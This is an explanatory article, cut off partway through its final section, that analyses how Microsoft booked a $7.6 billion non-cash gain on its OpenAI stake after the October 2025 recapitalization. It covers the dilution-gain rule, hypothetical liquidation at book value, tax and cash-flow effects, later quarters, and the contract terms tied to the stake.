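# Microsoft's accounting gain on its OpenAI stake after the October 2025 recapitalization

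## What Microsoft owned and what changed in October 2025

Microsoft's net income for the quarter ended December 31, 2025, included a gain of $7.6 billion after tax, or $10.0 billion before tax, from its investments in OpenAI. Microsoft received no cash from the gain. Most of it came from the accounting for OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2025, when OpenAI exchanged the interests in its old for-profit arm for equity in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC.

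Microsoft (2026) reported the after-tax gain in its January 28, 2026 earnings release as $7,583 million, or $1.02 of the quarter's $5.16 in diluted earnings per share. The pre-tax figure is in Microsoft's *Form 10-Q*, the quarterly report that US-listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. To calculate cash from operations, the cash flow statement in that filing subtracts $9.9 billion of gains on investments and derivatives from net income of $38.5 billion, which is the usual treatment for income that brought in no cash. The $2.4 billion difference between the pre-tax and after-tax figures is tax. Some of that was probably not cash either, because Microsoft attributed a rise in its tax rate in a later filing partly to deferred tax on the gain, which is tax that a company books now and expects to pay later.

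### The money Microsoft put in

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors while limiting their returns, and in July of that year Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. A second deal, for up to $2 billion, followed in March 2021, and a third, for $10 billion, in January 2023. GeekWire reconstructed this history from more than 200 documents, many of them made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The 2021 deal stayed private until January 2023, when OpenAI (2023) described the third investment only as a "multi-billion dollar investment".

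The three deals add up to $13 billion, the total Microsoft gives for its funding commitments. Microsoft had not paid all of it when the recapitalization took place. It had funded $11.6 billion by September 30, 2025, according to the filing excerpt in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. By December 31, it had funded $11.7 billion. Microsoft therefore funded roughly $0.1 billion in the quarter in which it booked a $10.0 billion gain on OpenAI, and it had $1.3 billion left to pay at the end of that quarter.

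### A claim with a ceiling

Before October 2025, Microsoft held an interest in OpenAI's for-profit arm, OpenAI Global, LLC, that entitled it to a share of profits up to a cap. It did not own ordinary shares in OpenAI. When OpenAI introduced this arrangement in 2019, it said it would negotiate a cap with each investor in advance and that any profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Returns for the first round of investors were capped at 100 times their investment.

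Accounts of the old structure still repeat that multiple. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, for instance, gives 100 times as the limit for investors in general. Microsoft's own limit was a far lower multiple. At the trial of Musk's suit in May 2026, his lawyer questioned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion, or about seven times the investment. A footnote provided for the amount to grow by 20% a year from 2025, GeekWire reported from the courtroom. At that rate the limit would double in a little under four years, so it was rising quickly by the time the two companies negotiated its removal.

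The contract term for this ceiling was "target redemption amount". *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported expert testimony that OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion to pay every holder its target. About a third of that would have gone to Microsoft. The nonprofit would have received only the profits left after those payments, and the 20% annual increases would have reduced that remainder. Nadella confirmed the $92 billion but objected to the implication that it was ever assured, saying the return could just as well have been zero.

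Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, doubted from the start that the caps would bind much in practice. In a July 2019 email, she wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and called it neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected most of the money to come from selling cloud computing.

The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake* also cites a reported claim by Microsoft on roughly 49% of OpenAI's profits in this period. That share of profits would have stopped at a ceiling, while the later 27% stake is a share of the whole company with no ceiling. The drop from 49% to 27% therefore doesn't mean that Microsoft gave up almost half of its holding.

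Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board under the old structure, but it had a form of veto. The 2019 partnership agreement required investors holding a majority of the contributed capital to approve "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, and Microsoft's first $1 billion made up 85% of that capital. A Microsoft executive testified that these rights covered a conversion into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft's consent to recapitalize, and a large financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of 2025.

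### What Microsoft received

The two companies signed a memorandum of understanding on September 11, 2025 and closed the transaction on October 28. By then Delaware's attorney general had issued a statement of no objection, and California's attorney general told Fortune that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

OpenAI's for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its owners' returns. The caps disappeared. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all equity holders now own the same type of stock and share proportionally in any rise in its value. That description may be slightly oversimplified, since Microsoft's filing refers to liquidation rights and priorities that differ from its ownership percentage, which affects how Microsoft calculates its income from the stake.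 The same agreement changed the companies' cloud, licence and revenue-sharing terms.

In their joint announcement of the deal, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27%, or 32.5% excluding the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds. Both figures are on an as-converted basis, meaning they treat all convertible interests as if they had already been converted into ordinary shares.

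Microsoft's stake could fall from 32.5% to 27% without Microsoft selling any shares. Suppose OpenAI had 100 shares and Microsoft held 32.5 of them. If OpenAI then issued about 20 new shares to other investors, Microsoft's 32.5 shares would be about 27% of the total. Microsoft links its accounting gain, called a dilution gain, to a decrease of this kind. A dilution gain is income that an investor books when a company it partly owns issues equity to others at a price that raises the investor's claim on the company's net assets, even though its percentage falls.

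Microsoft and OpenAI negotiated the 32.5% figure, and much of the argument was about OpenAI's valuation. Microsoft was exchanging a claim capped in dollars, so the more OpenAI was worth beyond such caps, the smaller the percentage that claim could justify. Each bank's estimate favored its client. GeekWire found in the court filings that Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, had valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, had valued it at $353 billion.

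### Where the $135 billion came from

The announcement valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion, well outside what either bank's estimate would support. That figure is 27% of $500 billion, the valuation at which OpenAI's employees had just sold some of their shares.

Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX*, reported the sale on October 2. Current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock to investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and T. Rowe Price. Because this was a secondary sale, the money went to the sellers and OpenAI raised nothing. The previous valuation, from a funding round led by SoftBank earlier in 2025, was $300 billion. At that valuation, a 27% stake would have been worth $81 billion.

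Professional investors, who had their own reasons to be careful, bought shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended that valuation in a deposition as what a willing buyer and a willing seller had agreed on. But the sale covered only about 1.3% of the company, and Ghaffary pointed out that a value from a secondary sale is separate from the one a startup sets when it completes a new funding round. Multiplying the $500 billion by Microsoft's much larger percentage stake gives $135 billion, but nobody had offered to buy the stake for that amount.

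The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion at the same price, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, so it controls the company even though its stake is slightly smaller than Microsoft's.

### How Microsoft accounts for the stake

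Microsoft uses the equity method, which applies when an investor has significant influence over a company but does not control it. The investor books its share of the company's profits and losses in its own income. If a company loses $10 and an investor owns 30% of it, the investor books a loss of $3. The carrying amount, which is the value of the stake on the investor's balance sheet, falls by the same $3. Changes in the stake's market value do not affect what the investor books, so it records no gain if outside buyers decide that the company is worth twice as much as before.

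OpenAI has been losing a great deal of money, so Microsoft had mostly recorded losses on its stake under the equity method. In the quarter to September 30, 2025, the investment reduced Microsoft's net income by about $3.1 billion. Windows Central reported that the filing seemed to imply a loss of $11.5 billion at OpenAI in those three months, which is $3.1 billion divided by 27%. That estimate is rough at best, because the $3.1 billion is an after-tax number. Microsoft's pre-tax loss on OpenAI was about $4.1 billion, judging by the difference between the net gains it later reported for the December quarter alone ($10.0 billion) and for the six months to December ($5.9 billion). Microsoft also calculates its share of OpenAI's results from what it would receive in a hypothetical liquidation, rather than by applying a simple percentage.

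A stake like this might have appeared in Microsoft's accounts in two other ways. The first is consolidation, in which a parent company adds all of a subsidiary's revenue, costs, assets and debts to its own. When the entity is a variable interest entity, as here, US rules require its "primary beneficiary" to consolidate it. The primary beneficiary has both the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's economic performance and a potentially significant exposure to its losses or benefits. Microsoft states in its filing that it is not the primary beneficiary of any such investment. Its 27% stake in OpenAI plainly gives it the exposure, but it seems to lack the power, because the Foundation chooses the whole board.

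The second is market value, which Microsoft generally uses for an equity investment when that value is readily determinable, as it is for shares listed on a stock exchange. OpenAI Group had no listed shares in 2025, even after the October sale. The $135 billion therefore does not appear on Microsoft's balance sheet, where all of its equity-method investments together totaled $11.5 billion on December 31, 2025.

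### Fiscal quarters and two versions of profit

Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July 1 to June 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so October to December 2025 was the second quarter of fiscal year 2026. The recapitalization closed on October 28, 2025, and Microsoft published its first-quarter results one day later. Those results covered only the three months to September 30, so the gain did not appear until the second-quarter results in January 2026.

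Microsoft also reports two versions of its profit. GAAP results follow US accounting rules (generally accepted accounting principles) and include the impact of its investments in OpenAI. Non-GAAP results, in these quarters, exclude that impact. Revenue and operating income are the same in both because Microsoft records gains and losses on the stake further down the income statement, under "other income (expense), net". The non-GAAP results still include what Microsoft earns by selling services to OpenAI.

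The table shows Microsoft's net income for the December quarter, the previous quarter and the same quarter a year earlier. The September-quarter figures come from Microsoft's October 29 release (Microsoft, 2025), which used the same definition.

| Quarter ended | GAAP net income | Effect of OpenAI investments | Non-GAAP net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | $24.1 billion | −$0.9 billion | $25.0 billion |
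| September 30, 2025 | $27.7 billion | −$3.1 billion | $30.8 billion |
| December 31, 2025 | $38.5 billion | +$7.6 billion | $30.9 billion |

From the September quarter to the December quarter, net income rose by almost $11 billion under GAAP but by about $0.1 billion excluding OpenAI. The gap was smaller year over year, with net income up 60% under GAAP and 23% excluding OpenAI. GAAP growth was higher because the investment had reduced profit in the earlier quarter and raised it in the later one.

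## How the recapitalization produced a $7.6 billion gain

Under the equity method, Microsoft normally records its share of OpenAI's profit or loss in its own income, and OpenAI was losing money. The gain came from another equity-method rule, which applies when a company issues new shares and an existing investor's ownership percentage falls.

### The dilution rule

Under ASC 323, the section of the Financial Accounting Standards Board's US standards on equity-method investments, an investor must account for new shares that a company it has invested in issues to others as if the investor had sold part of its own stake. In simple cases, the investor compares its claim on the company's net assets (assets minus liabilities, at the values in the company's own books) before and after the issue. It records any difference as a gain or loss in its income.

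In a hypothetical example, an investor owns 40% of a company with net assets of $25. Its share of those assets is $10, and its balance sheet carries the stake at that amount. Outsiders then pay the company $75 for new shares that make up a quarter of the enlarged company. Net assets rise to $100. The investor's stake falls to 30%, but its share of net assets rises to $30. It books a gain of $20 and raises the carrying amount of its stake from $10 to $30. It receives no cash, because the $75 went to the company.

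The investor's gain resembles a gain on a sale. When its stake fell from 40% to 30%, the investor gave up a quarter of its claim on the old net assets, and that quarter was worth $2.50. In return it got a 30% claim on the new $75, worth $22.50, for a gain of $20. Unlike someone who had sold shares, the investor didn't receive the $22.50 in cash. The money is still in the company, which can spend it.

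The rule can also produce a loss. If the outsiders had paid only $5 for the same quarter of the company, net assets would have been $30 and the investor's 30% would have been $9, a loss of $1. The investor breaks even if the outsiders pay about $8.33, the book value of the new shares. Buyers of shares in a fast-growing AI company usually pay far more than book value because they are paying for expected growth that doesn't appear in the company's books. An investor in such a company can therefore record losses from the company's operations and gains from its fundraising.

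Only the issue of new shares can produce a dilution gain for Microsoft, so the October 2025 employee share sale, in which OpenAI issued none, could not have contributed. Microsoft doesn't say which issues of equity it counted. OpenAI's recent funding rounds account for the drop in Microsoft's stake from 32.5% to 27%, so the equity issued to investors in those rounds probably caused most of the dilution.

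### Hypothetical liquidation at book value

In the example, the investor's claim is its percentage of net assets. Microsoft uses a more complicated method, called hypothetical liquidation at book value (HLBV), because, it says, "our liquidation rights and priorities differ from our underlying ownership interest". Liquidation rights determine how much each owner receives, and in what order, if a company closes and pays out what it has left.

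At the end of each reporting period, an investor using hypothetical liquidation at book value (HLBV) calculates what it would receive if the company turned all its assets into cash at book value, paid its debts and distributed the rest to its owners under their contracts. The investor compares this payout with the one from the end of the previous period, adjusts for any money it has put in or taken out, and books the change as income or loss. The method applies even if nobody expects a liquidation.

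A second invented example shows how much the contracts can matter. Suppose an owner can take either the first $10 of any payout or 27% of the whole payout, whichever is larger. The company's net assets fall from $30 to $20. A 27% share would have been worth $8.10 before the fall and $5.40 after it, so the owner would choose the $10 both times. Its payout hasn't changed, so it books no loss. With a simple 27% share, it would have booked a loss of $2.70.

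The table continues the example through a further loss and then a large profit. The company issues no new shares at any stage.

| Company's net assets | Owner's payout | Income under HLBV | Income with a simple 27% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 at the start | $10.00 | | |
| Fall to $20 | $10.00 | $0.00 | −$2.70 |
| Fall to $6 | $6.00 | −$4.00 | −$3.78 |
| Rise to $100 | $27.00 | +$21.00 | +$25.38 |

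The first claim protects this owner only while the company has more than $10 left. Below $10, the owner bears every further dollar of loss, even though it nominally owns 27%. So an investor's income under HLBV can be much higher or lower than its percentage share of the company's profit or loss.

Microsoft's actual liquidation rights may differ considerably from those in the example. Its filing describes the method but gives no dollar amount for any priority claim.

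### Whether the method was new

Microsoft probably started using HLBV for OpenAI in the December quarter. In its filing for the September quarter, Microsoft wrote that it used the equity method and recognized its "share of OpenAI's income or loss" in other income. Windows Central and Deep Quarry, an accounting newsletter, both quoted this passage, which does not mention HLBV.

Better evidence comes from the transcript of Microsoft's January 28, 2026 earnings call (Microsoft, 2026). Hood said that Microsoft still used the equity method but, because of the recapitalization, would "now" book its share of any change in OpenAI's net assets rather than its share of the operating profit or loss in OpenAI's income statement. This is a fair short description of HLBV, and the word "now" suggests a change.

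If so, Microsoft's results for the September and December quarters rest on different calculations. The September loss was Microsoft's share of OpenAI's loss, while the December figure also reflects money that OpenAI raised. When investors buy new shares, their money increases a company's net assets but does not count as profit.

The new method only partly explains the gain, although Hood's statement that Microsoft "therefore" recorded one makes it sound like the whole cause. An investor that had always booked a plain percentage of profits would also have had to apply the dilution rule when OpenAI issued equity above book value. HLBV affects the size of the gain because it determines what Microsoft's claim was worth before and after the recapitalization.

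GeekWire reported that Microsoft expected to record accounting losses under the same method in future quarters as OpenAI spent down its cash. The losses depend on what OpenAI spends the cash on. Paying salaries or renting computing power reduces its net assets immediately. Buying a server replaces one asset with another, so net assets fall only as the server depreciates.

### From $10.0 billion to $7.6 billion

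The pre-tax gain from the OpenAI investments in the December quarter was $9,978 million. Microsoft reported it within "other income (expense), net", which totaled $9,971 million. The other items in that category nearly canceled out, leaving a net loss of $7 million. For example, Microsoft earned $840 million in interest and dividends and paid $736 million in interest.

This table separates the OpenAI effect from the rest of Microsoft's results for the quarter. Microsoft published the adjusted figures for other income, net income and earnings per share. The adjusted figures for income before tax and income tax follow by subtraction.

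| In millions, except per share | GAAP | OpenAI effect | Excluding OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | $38,275 | $0 | $38,275 |
| Other income (expense), net | $9,971 | $9,978 | −$7 |
| Income before tax | $48,246 | $9,978 | $38,268 |
| Income tax | $9,788 | $2,395 | $7,393 |
| Net income | $38,458 | $7,583 | $30,875 |
| Diluted earnings per share | $5.16 | $1.02 | $4.14 |

The gain therefore made up about a fifth of GAAP net income. The per-share effect is $7,583 million divided by 7,460 million diluted shares, a count that includes shares Microsoft may still issue under employee stock awards.

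Most of the OpenAI gain is in the "Other, net" line of other income, which was $9,541 million, or $437 million less than the OpenAI gain. Microsoft says this line primarily reflects gains and losses on equity-method investments, including OpenAI, so its other equity-method stakes probably lost money in the quarter. This would fit Hood's remark on the call that, apart from OpenAI, net losses on investments had left other income lower than expected.

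Associated Press' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026) correctly describes Microsoft's $30.9 billion net profit as excluding OpenAI, but wrongly says that profit was higher, at $38.5 billion, "when not incorporating its OpenAI investments". The $38.5 billion figure includes those investments. OpenAI added a gain this quarter, so excluding it lowers the profit.

The article also attributed the $38.5 billion to "a new accounting practice" that Microsoft would use from then on. This may be a garbled version of Hood's comment about net assets. Microsoft had already reported a second profit figure without OpenAI in its October 2025 earnings release, so that practice was not new. Analysts surveyed by FactSet had expected $3.91 a share, and Microsoft beat that by 23 cents on the adjusted figure. Anyone comparing the GAAP figure with the forecast would instead see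 a beat of $1.25, most of it from the accounting entry.

### Tax and cash

The $2,395 million of tax is 24% of the gain. Microsoft had not sold any of its stake, so it had no sale proceeds from which to pay tax. But the gain raised the stake's carrying amount in Microsoft's accounts, and a company generally books deferred tax on the difference when an asset's carrying amount rises above its value for tax purposes.

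Microsoft's overall tax rate was 20% in the quarter, up from 18% a year earlier. Microsoft attributes the increase to the deferred tax on the gain and to changes in how its earnings and taxes were split between the United States and other countries. Removing OpenAI from both income and tax lowers the rate from 20.3%, the unrounded figure, to about 19.3%, so the gain added about one percentage point.

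Removing the gain is one of several steps from net income to cash from operations in the December quarter:

| Cash flow item | In millions |
|---|---|
| Net income | $38,458 |
| Gains on investments and derivatives | −$9,931 |
| Deferred income taxes | +$4,446 |
| Depreciation, amortization and other | +$9,198 |
| Stock-based compensation | +$3,219 |
| Changes in operating assets and liabilities | −$9,632 |
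| Net cash from operations | $35,758 |

The $9,931 million reversal removes the pre-tax gain. It differs from the $9,978 million gain because it covers all of Microsoft's investments and derivatives, some of which made losses. Microsoft also adds back $4,446 million of deferred tax, which it had deducted in calculating net income but not yet paid. That figure also covers the whole company, and Microsoft doesn't specify how much of it relates to OpenAI. If all $2,395 million of the tax on the gain was deferred, the OpenAI gain had no effect on cash from operations.

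Cash from operations and GAAP net income both rose 60% from a year earlier, but the match is a coincidence, so the cash figure doesn't confirm the profit figure. Hood credited strong cloud billings and collections for the increase in cash, and the accounting gain can't have contributed to it.

### What Microsoft did not disclose

Microsoft has not published the dilution gain separately. The $10.0 billion is a net figure that combines that gain with Microsoft's share of OpenAI's other results for the quarter. Microsoft says only that the net gains "primarily relate to the dilution gain". GeekWire attributed the full $10 billion to the recapitalization, which goes slightly further than the filing.

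The dilution gain alone was probably larger than $10.0 billion, because OpenAI's ongoing losses would have offset part of it. If Microsoft's share of those losses had matched its pre-tax loss of about $4.1 billion in the September quarter, the dilution gain would have been about $14 billion. This figure is only an illustration, because Microsoft's share of the losses under HLBV could have been much smaller or larger.

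It is also unclear which months of OpenAI's results the figure includes. Microsoft may record equity-method investments up to three months late when it can't get financial information in time, though it still records major events in the quarter they happen. Microsoft doesn't say whether it records OpenAI's results late. If it does, the December quarter could combine the October recapitalization with OpenAI's operating results from an earlier period.

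The published figures also leave out the inputs to the dilution calculation, which are OpenAI's net assets before and after the recapitalization, the amount of new equity and Microsoft's rights in a liquidation. If Microsoft's claim had simply gone from 32.5% of the old net assets to 27% of the new ones, and OpenAI's net assets had been zero beforehand, a $10 billion dilution gain would have required about $37 billion of new equity. With $20 billion of net assets beforehand, the same gain would have required about $41 billion. A $14 billion gain with no net assets beforehand would have required about $52 billion. An outsider can't tell from the published figures which of these estimates, if any, is close.

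Deloitte & Touche, Microsoft's auditor, reviewed the December-quarter statements and reported that it knew of no material changes they needed. A review relies mainly on analysis and questions to management, and is much narrower than an audit. Microsoft's annual report for fiscal year 2026, which covers the same quarter, still gives no separate amount for the recapitalization. It refers to "dilution gains" from the recapitalization and from other funding activity during the year.

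## What the gain says about the value of the stake

Microsoft's $7.6 billion gain is weak evidence of what its OpenAI stake is worth. The gain measures a change in Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's net assets at book value, so OpenAI's market price affected it only by determining how much new investors paid in. At the end of 2025, the stake's estimated market value was $135 billion, more than 11 times its carrying amount.

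### Cash, carrying amount and market value

Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of its $13 billion commitment to OpenAI by June 30, 2026, according to its annual report for the fiscal year ending that day (*Form 10-K*, 2026). The company reports a combined carrying amount for all its equity-method investments but no separate figure for OpenAI, so the total is an upper limit on the carrying amount of the OpenAI stake.

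| | December 31, 2025 | June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid into OpenAI | $11.7 billion | $11.9 billion |
| Carrying amount of all equity-method investments | $11.5 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Microsoft's stake if OpenAI is worth $500 billion | $135 billion | $125 billion |

The last row falls because Microsoft's stake shrank from about 27% to about 25%. The $125 billion is probably too low, because investors who buy new shares also add money to the company. If OpenAI had issued the extra shares at the October 2025 price, its valuation would have risen to about $540 billion, and Microsoft's 25% would still have been worth $135 billion. At a higher price, each additional $100 billion of valuation would add $25 billion to the stake, though Microsoft's accounts would not show that increase directly.

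The first two rows are close partly by coincidence. The stake's carrying amount should roughly equal the cash Microsoft paid in, adjusted for the gains and losses Microsoft has booked on it. Before tax, Microsoft lost $1.5 billion on OpenAI in fiscal year 2024 and $4.8 billion in 2025, then gained $6.5 billion in 2026. These nearly cancel out, leaving a net gain of about $0.3 billion. Adding that to the $11.9 billion in cash gives an estimated carrying amount of $12.2 billion.

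This estimate must be slightly too high, because it exceeds the $12.0 billion total for all equity-method investments. It leaves out any losses from before July 2023, and Microsoft says only that its OpenAI results come "primarily" from the equity-method stake. Still, OpenAI probably makes up most of that total, which rose by $5.5 billion in the second half of 2025. Microsoft booked $5.9 billion of net gains on OpenAI in the same period.

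By the same arithmetic, the carrying amount was roughly $1 billion on September 30, 2025, four weeks before the recapitalization closed. By then Microsoft had invested $11.6 billion and recorded more than $10 billion of losses. The December gain therefore mostly reversed earlier accounting losses. Over the three fiscal years combined, OpenAI added only $217 million to Microsoft's net income after tax.

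### A gain without a higher price

om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) interpreted the dilution gain as meaning that Microsoft's smaller stake was worth more. This is true of its book value, but the market value could have moved in the opposite direction.

The hypothetical investor's stake fell from 40% to 30% when outsiders paid $75 for a quarter of the company, a price that values the whole company at $300. If the market had valued the company at $600 a month earlier, the market value of the investor's stake would have fallen from $240 to $90. The investor would still have booked the $20 gain, because $75 was far more than the book value of the new shares.

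In October 2025, the employee share sale raised the estimated value of a 27% stake by $54 billion, but Microsoft booked no gain from it.

The dilution gain shows that investors paid more than book value for OpenAI's new equity, but this is usual for fast-growing companies.

A fall in OpenAI's share price would also be slow to appear in Microsoft's accounts. Microsoft periodically checks for signs that an investment like this is worth less than its carrying amount, and if it is, records an impairment, or write-down. The 25% stake has a carrying amount of at most $12.0 billion, so OpenAI's valuation would have to drop below about $48 billion, more than 90% down from $500 billion, before an impairment arose. Microsoft could go on booking its share of OpenAI's losses in the meantime, but those would reflect OpenAI's spending rather than its share price.

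### The quarters after the recapitalization

Microsoft has not recorded an OpenAI gain of similar size since the one in December 2025. The table shows how much the OpenAI investments added to or subtracted from Microsoft's net income, after tax.

| Period | OpenAI effect, in millions | GAAP net income, in millions | OpenAI effect per diluted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 | −$3,620 | $101,832 | −$0.49 |
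| Quarter to September 30, 2025 | −$3,086 | $27,747 | −$0.41 |
| Quarter to December 31, 2025 | +$7,583 | $38,458 | +$1.02 |
| Quarter to March 31, 2026 | about −$14 | $31,778 | about $0.00 |
| Quarter to June 30, 2026 | +$480 | $35,766 | +$0.07 |
| Fiscal year 2026 | +$4,963 | $133,749 | +$0.67 |
| Quarter to September 30, 2026 | +$207 | $36,629 | +$0.03 |

The March figure is the fiscal-year total minus the other three quarters. Microsoft (2026) reported in April that net income for the March 2026 quarter had grown 23% under GAAP and 20% excluding OpenAI. Because OpenAI had almost no effect on the 2026 quarter, the difference must come from the loss Microsoft recorded a year earlier.

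Microsoft had expected accounting losses in the three quarters from January to September 2026 as OpenAI spent its cash, according to GeekWire. It instead recorded a combined gain of $673 million, most likely because of the further dilution gains it mentions in its annual report.

Microsoft still reported a stake of approximately 27% in its filing for the March quarter, but approximately 25% in its annual report three months later. If Microsoft's own number of shares did not change, a fall from exactly 27% to exactly 25% would require an 8% increase in OpenAI's total number of shares. Because both percentages are rounded, the true increase could be anywhere from about 4% to 12%.

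Microsoft doesn't give the size or date of the later dilution gains. They were presumably much smaller than the first, since Microsoft attributes the year's net gain primarily to the recapitalization. They also may not account for the whole result, since hypothetical liquidation at book value (HLBV) may have reduced Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses.

Microsoft (2026) reported in its July 29 earnings release that net gains from OpenAI increased its net income by $480 million in the June quarter. The release lists the "Impact from OpenAI" as $(480) million, which is easy to mistake for a loss because accountants normally use parentheses for negative numbers. Here the parentheses mean that Microsoft subtracts the gain from GAAP net income to remove OpenAI's effect, which reduces the figure from $35,766 million to $35,286 million. For the June quarter of 2025, when OpenAI caused a loss, the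 same column shows $1,575 million without parentheses because Microsoft adds the loss back.

Microsoft's pre-tax gain for the June quarter was about $0.6 billion, the $6.5 billion gain for the year minus the $5.9 billion recorded by March. It would therefore be wrong to report the $600 million as a write-down.

Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release, published on October 28, 2026, uses the same layout for the September quarter, with $(207) million in the OpenAI column. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) correctly called this a net gain. Net income rose 32% under GAAP and 18% excluding OpenAI. This gap comes mostly from the $3,086 million loss a year earlier, which accounts for 94% of the $3,293 million swing. The accounting gain was also tiny compared with the $10 billion in revenue that Microsoft earned from OpenAI that quarter, a figure that *Bigger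 than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) took from the quarterly filing.

### Estimating OpenAI's losses from Microsoft's accounts

Some readers have tried to work out OpenAI's results from Microsoft's filings. The best-known figure is an $11.5 billion loss for the September 2025 quarter, which Windows Central credited to The Register.

Besides starting from an after-tax figure, that estimate relies on a doubtful percentage. Microsoft received its 27% stake on October 28, after the quarter had ended. During the quarter it held a capped claim on profits, which some reports put at 49%. The result changes a good deal with the choice of inputs:

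| Microsoft's loss | Assumed share of OpenAI's loss | Implied OpenAI loss |
|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion after tax | 27% | $11.5 billion |
| $4.1 billion before tax | 27% | $15.2 billion |
| $4.1 billion before tax | 32.5%, the stake before recent funding rounds | $12.6 billion |
| $4.1 billion before tax | 49% | $8.4 billion |

Every row assumes that Microsoft bore a fixed percentage of OpenAI's losses. Under HLBV, its share could have been very different from any of these percentages, though Microsoft probably adopted that method only in the following quarter. If Microsoft records OpenAI's results late, the loss could also be from the April-to-June quarter.

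It is still reasonable to conclude that OpenAI lost several billion dollars in a quarter, but the evidence doesn't support a figure nearly as precise as $11.5 billion.

The division doesn't work for later quarters. The $10.0 billion pre-tax gain in the December quarter came mostly from new equity, which is not profit for OpenAI, so dividing it by 27% would wrongly suggest that OpenAI made a $37 billion profit in three months. The small gains in 2026 are equally poor evidence that OpenAI's business was breaking even.

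### Why the gain on Anthropic was different

Microsoft also owns a stake in Anthropic, an AI developer that competes with OpenAI. In the June 2026 quarter, Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on that investment, several times its OpenAI gain for the same period.

The earnings release doesn't state which accounting rule produced the Anthropic gain. It was probably the measurement alternative, which Microsoft uses for some unlisted shares when it doesn't have significant influence over the company. Under this rule, an investor carries its shares at cost, less any impairment, and adjusts that figure when identical or similar shares in the same company sell at an observable price.

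The annual report is consistent with this explanation. Microsoft's investments under the measurement alternative grew from $2.9 billion to $12.4 billion during the fiscal year, through some combination of purchases and higher prices. Its unrealized gains on equity investments it still held rose from $0.5 billion to $4.4 billion, which is large enough to include the whole Anthropic gain. Microsoft's equity derivatives gained only $1.9 billion all year, so they can't account for the Anthropic gain alone. If Microsoft had held Anthropic as a debt security, an ordinary rise in its value would not have been included in net income.

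Suppose an investor pays $10 for a small stake and accounts for it under the measurement alternative, and the company later sells similar shares at three times the price. The investor raises the stake's carrying amount to $30 and books a $20 gain, even if the company is losing money. An equity-method investor would book only the increase in its claim on the company's net assets.

The accounting treatment depends on the investor's relationship with the company. An investor with significant influence can affect how the business is run, so the equity method treats it somewhat like a part-owner and records its share of the company's profits or losses. A passive investor mostly holds a security that it might sell, and a recent price is useful evidence of what it could get. Oddly, this means Microsoft's profits reflect changes in market price more directly for a company it influences less.

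If the measurement alternative had applied to OpenAI, and Microsoft had judged the employees' shares similar enough to its own, it could have carried its stake at $135 billion in October 2025. Its cumulative gain over the cash it had invested would have been about $123 billion, more than its net income for fiscal year 2025. The comparison isn't exact, because Microsoft would have had to consider differences between the shares' rights, and its own liquidation rights are unusual.

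Microsoft's adjusted profit excludes gains and losses on OpenAI but not on Anthropic, so the $35.3 billion of adjusted net income for the June quarter includes the Anthropic gain. Microsoft disclosed that gain separately, as one of several items that had affected its results compared with its April guidance.

Microsoft would stop using the equity method if it lost significant influence over OpenAI. A stock-market listing alone would not end its use, because the method can also apply to listed companies. Under US accounting rules, an investor is generally presumed to have significant influence if it holds at least 20% of a company's voting stock, although other ties also count. For Microsoft's stake to fall from 25% to 20%, OpenAI would have to increase its share count by 25%. If Microsoft then concluded that it no longer had significant influence, its own profits would start to reflect changes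 in OpenAI's share price, continuously if the shares were listed and otherwise whenever comparable shares were sold.

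## The terms attached to the stake and the incentives they create

In fiscal year 2026, Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from selling to OpenAI, far more than its net pre-tax gain of $6.5 billion on its investments in the company. The revenue comes from contracts that the two companies renegotiated alongside the recapitalization and changed again in April 2026.

### The October 2025 agreement

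Several of the terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work. OpenAI would decide when to declare AGI, and a new provision required an independent panel of experts to verify the declaration. In their October 2025 announcement, the companies did not define AGI or specify who would choose the experts or what test they would apply.

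Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The rights did not cover OpenAI's consumer hardware.

A shorter licence covered research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. It would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, and it included models intended only for research or internal use. Model architecture, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running and fine-tuning models did not count as research, so Microsoft would keep its rights to those for longer.

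Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, remained the only cloud for OpenAI's API until AGI. Other companies use the API to build OpenAI's models into their own software. OpenAI could use any cloud to offer its other products and to sell API access to US national security customers. It could also develop some products with other companies and release certain open-weight models, which anyone can download.

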